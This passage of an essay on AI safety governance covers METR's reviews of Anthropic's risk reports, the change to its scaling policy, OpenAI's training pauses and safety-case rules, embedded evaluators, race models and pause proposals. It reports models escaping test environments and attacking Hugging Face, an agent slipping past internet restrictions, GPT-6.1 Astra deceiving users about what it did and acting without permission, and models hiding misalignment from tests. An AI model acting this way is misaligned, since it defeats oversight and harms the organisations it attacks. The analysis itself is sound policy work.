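A company could answer this by giving each limitation a probability and including it in the calculation. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that researchers would detect misalignment 90 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that models can hide it completely. The overall chance of missing it is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28 per cent. Finding nothing would lower the probability of misalignment from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, almost three times the 0.5 per cent calculated without the limitation. Most of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that models can hide misalignment.

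### METR's reviews of the misalignment argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment since the company's first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). That report, written as practice for possible future obligations, assessed models from the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

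Anthropic (2025) thought the pilot's evidence gave strong reassurance about plans that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but weaker reassurance about simpler plans. The pilot also went out of date quickly, since it covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already on sale when it appeared.

METR's review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is more critical of the reasoning. Mowshowitz summarises the reviewers' position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check its evidence against the company's records.

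Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions in response to the company. But the power to veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, since outsiders would not see an unfavourable one that the company had blocked.

### METR's reviews of the R&D argument

METR has disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about automated R&D. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Models already did too well on Anthropic's tests for the results to set a useful upper limit on their abilities, so the case depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

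METR published two versions of this review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the report (METR, 2026). In the updated version, METR still found the support inadequate. METR was criticizing the argument, which did not require it to believe that the risk was high.

For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR spent eleven weeks studying unpublished test scores and information about training, and interviewing researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

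AI would reach that threshold by speeding up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Both of METR's conclusions can be true because the threshold concerns capability rather than risk.

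The measurements are too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate for October 2026 was that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The threshold of 2 is near the middle of both ranges.

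Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may also depend on whether it counts only the speed-up caused by AI. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the total rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below the threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

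METR's findings also suggest that surveying staff about their productivity would be a poor substitute for measuring how fast the models are improving. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's measured progress had only doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up everything a project depends on.

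Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate of how much AI contributed because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its thresholds, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

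His concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but the redactions force the public to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR does not sell the models and had enough access to disagree with Anthropic.

By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, which the August report did not cover. If the pace of progress has doubled, a risk report also goes out of date about twice as fast. The claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities may go out of date especially quickly, because a small increase in ability could make it false, and tests might not reveal the new ability.

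## Making training and release depend on the evidence

Tests, safety cases and risk reports reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. When METR criticised Anthropic's argument about automated R&D in May 2026, no rule required the company to stop anything, and it later released more capable models.

Developers usually tie decisions to evidence through an if-then commitment. If a model crosses a capability threshold and the developer cannot provide the matching safeguards, the developer must stop training or withhold the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting in all three company policies it compared.

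### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched each level of capability with safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

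Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that a very good policy of this kind could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, because developers would probably see strong signs of danger before a catastrophe (*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, 2023). One reader called the figure "wild". Karnofsky argued more modestly in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products.

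The policy worked roughly as intended in May 2025. Anthropic's evaluators found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices make biological weapons, so the company added filters and tighter security before releasing it. But Anthropic was able to meet the policy's requirements, so the episode did not show whether it would stop if it couldn't.

The next requirements were harder to meet. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misalignment. Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that such ability was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the implied commitment to pause.

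Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the security the old policy described. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports.

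The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this among the company's arguments. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do. It also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, publishes nonbinding safety goals, and issues a risk report every three to six months. In April it clarified that it can still choose to pause, as any company can.

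The strongest complaints were about trust. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on the same post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had given up firm barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

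Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it would not keep. That is a reasonable view of Anthropic's choice in 2026, but it is less reassuring about if-then commitments, because Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part of the first one before any model had tested it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

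OpenAI acted more cautiously after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's explanation for stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal. A safety finding did stop this release, but customers would have noticed and disliked these faults, so OpenAI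 also had a commercial reason to act. It would have had no such reason to hold back a model that behaved well in tests and deceived people only when the stakes were high.

### A written case before training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should begin or continue. They apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The team responsible must write a structured argument covering how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says these arguments should ideally become full safety cases, but accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

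The guidelines try to make it easy for one worried person to stop a run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the case. Each can veto the run.
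- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause is particularly useful because it stops the project if nobody responds to an alert, whereas normally someone has to interrupt an expensive project and justify doing so. However, the pause only works if the monitor raises an alert, and someone can acknowledge an alert without dealing with the problem.

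The vetoes are weaker than they look because every reviewer works for OpenAI and faces the company's deadlines. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants the company to treat an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it, which is sensible because a blocked attempt still reveals something about the model. He doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

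The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines do not cover a model's use inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. During research, the model trains without access to the live internet, and OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Employees then use the model for practical work, and finally outsiders do. As the model gains access to more of the world, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the system around it.

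This order makes sense because it tests containment before the model has much to escape to. OpenAI still conducts the review itself. The company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. It has not published a risk level above which a model must fail the review.

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's rules

Anthropic has also slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training for its next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. The company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

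Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. But outsiders can't confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did delay something.

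Amodei also proposed legislation with five parts. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop future models. The law would block the training or release of any model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

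In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for work on safety and security. If a company finishes a better model every three months, a 14-day wait would still let it use the newest model for most of that time, while a 90-day wait would keep its capabilities research one model behind. The company also has to decide which projects count as safety work, and many improve both safety and capability.

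### Who checks the evidence

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can see more than it publishes. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Under a later agreement, METR staff can use Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees should share information with them. The agreement excludes some subjects, including model architectures (the models' internal designs), because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

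The architecture exception could matter a great deal. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so monitors can read it. A new design might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 say they had raised this concern inside the company. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute that and fear the company will use their case to justify closing a channel to outside oversight.

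In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. One is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Altman promised.

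The agreement also limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can say that OpenAI refused to do so. These terms are better than those of METR's August review, which let Anthropic veto the whole report. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings in an earlier pilot.

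Evaluators depend on the company for access to its models as well as for publication, and a company that dislikes one report may not invite the same people back. Anthropic has moved some control away from its managers by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, approve its choice of reviewers and request reviews. A law could go further by making access compulsory and letting a regulator choose the evaluators. The law would also have to give someone the power to act on the evaluators' findings, because none of these arrangements lets evaluators stop a training run.

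### What the law requires

Most existing legal duties concern a developer's procedures, not the level of risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Illinois has added an audit requirement. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also set criteria in advance for accepting each major risk, and must not go ahead if a model fails them. But the signatories write these criteria themselves, usually as levels of capability, so the code does not set a common risk threshold.

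Legal duties can also fail to cover much of what a company does internally. The framework OpenAI (2026) wrote to meet California's and Europe's rules applies to its released models. OpenAI says the framework covers internal models only in some cases, and then for risks from models that get around oversight. The company says its own safety policy goes further than the law requires.

In September, six American companies agreed to a White House accord on controlling their own AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

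### Why one careful developer is not enough

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed why competition undermines caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

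A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care which of them wins safely, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can beat it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. So the second team will leave the leader alone only if

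s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 per cent.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses μ/(n × e), again capped at 1. The table's values come from both formulas with μ = 1, averaged over the possible leads when capabilities are known.

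| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the case for having developers publish how fast their AI systems are improving. But the model leaves out agreements to slow down, which developers could not trust without some way to check on each other.

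The percentages depend on invented units, and real races are more complicated, since there may be no single winner and some safety work makes a product better. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which customers and recruits reward careful companies and competitors copy them. This has happened to some extent, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by copying a long pause.

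Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy follows much the same logic as the model. Williams and Freund explain that the company will adopt stronger safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Each company can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little, even if they would all be safer stopping together. OpenAI makes a related argument for international standards, which it says could solve collective-action problems (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

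### Stopping when the safety case fails

One way to make every company stop at the same point is to require a safety case from all of them. If independent auditors found a company's case unconvincing, the company would have to halt until it had dealt with their concerns. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development or release so that safety work can keep up. The requirement is appealing because it would not delay systems that developers can show to be safe.

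In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this policy slows development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. A company that stops just before a dangerous release already has the dangerous model, or a recipe for it, and somebody could steal either one. Westover cites reports that outside researchers had recently broken into Anthropic's systems.

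He adds that rivals will find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop later, but can see that it is serious if it slows down now. The policy could also discourage companies from releasing models or testing them realistically, since either might reveal behaviour that would force a halt. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

The objection about timing is strongest against a rule that applies only to release. OpenAI's guidelines call for a written case before training continues, and Amodei wants assessments before training and internal use. Either approach would catch some dangers earlier but would do little about the theft of a company's research ideas, as opposed to its models.

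Westover's second, more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If auditors held to a strict standard, every such model would fail and the policy would amount to a ban. He expects them to relax the standard instead, because the judgements would be subjective and the pressure to continue would be great. Companies would then carry on as before with official approval.

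The record so far mostly supports him. Greenblatt also doubted that companies could make a convincing case in time, and METR's criticism did not stop Anthropic. But neither example involved auditors with legal power to stop a company, so they don't show how such auditors would behave. A legislature could help by deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the rule were that an unclear case fails, disagreement among the auditors would stop the model.

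### Limiting the use of AI in AI research

Westover prefers rules that do not depend on judging each model's risk. As a stopgap, he suggests that American law bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research and development. Other options are to ban the use of models made after January 2026 for that work, or to limit the computing power companies use for it, perhaps to a tenth of what they used at the end of 2026 or even to zero.

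These limits would directly slow the process of using AI to build better AI. A company that finished a better model every three months would have to do its research with a model two generations old. An inspector could check a model's age or a computing budget without deciding whether the model was secretly misaligned, so a company would find it much harder to satisfy these rules with a clever argument.

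The limits are also crude. They would restrict a harmless new model as much as a dangerous one, and companies could still release the dangerous one to the public. Someone would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which often uses the same tools and staff. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work, so inspectors would need to see much more than a budget. Westover does not present the limits as sufficient. He also wants companies to defend themselves against hostile governments, and researchers to develop a proper science of risk assessment while the limits are in force.

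### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement to implement such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track advanced chips and restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build. Westover would also like governments to attempt an international ban.

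A ban puts the burden of proof on those who want to build the system. Amodei roughly reverses this, writing that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

However, "scientific consensus" is a vague condition for lifting a ban. The statement gives no acceptable probability of disaster and no procedure for deciding when scientists agree. Some researchers who want to proceed will always have money at stake, and a few opponents may never accept any evidence. A government could define the condition more precisely, for example by requiring a panel without financial interests to agree that the risk is below a stated threshold. Enforcing the ban would get harder as researchers found ways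 to train powerful models on fewer chips, so the institute's plan also covers research, although inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a large data centre.

### China and the cost of delay

The most common objection to a pause is that China would not join it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In 2023, Christiano thought that a long, well-enforced global pause covering computing hardware as well as AI training would reduce risk significantly, but that the effects of pausing large training runs only in the West would be more ambiguous.

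Westover replies that the American lead of several months is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American work. If they are eight months behind and would advance at only half speed without new American models to learn from, a six-month American pause would shrink the lead to five months. If they didn't depend on American work at all, the pause would shrink it to two. The remaining lead would probably be between the two at first, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models American companies had already released.

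A lead is worth little if someone can steal it. Better security would do more to make a pause practical than another few weeks of progress would. Governments can also slow Chinese developers, and Amodei supports bills restricting their access to chips. These replies work well for a pause of months but are much weaker for one lasting many years. For a pause that long, the United States would need an agreement with China that both countries could verify.

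Delay would also postpone AI's benefits, and how much that matters depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today count and AI would prevent every death, a six-month restriction would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a twenty-year ban by about 15. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent could therefore support the restriction and reject the ban, while someone who agrees with Tegmark's estimate of over 90 per cent could support both. A longtermist could support both at either estimate, as long as other dangers did not grow too much in the meantime.
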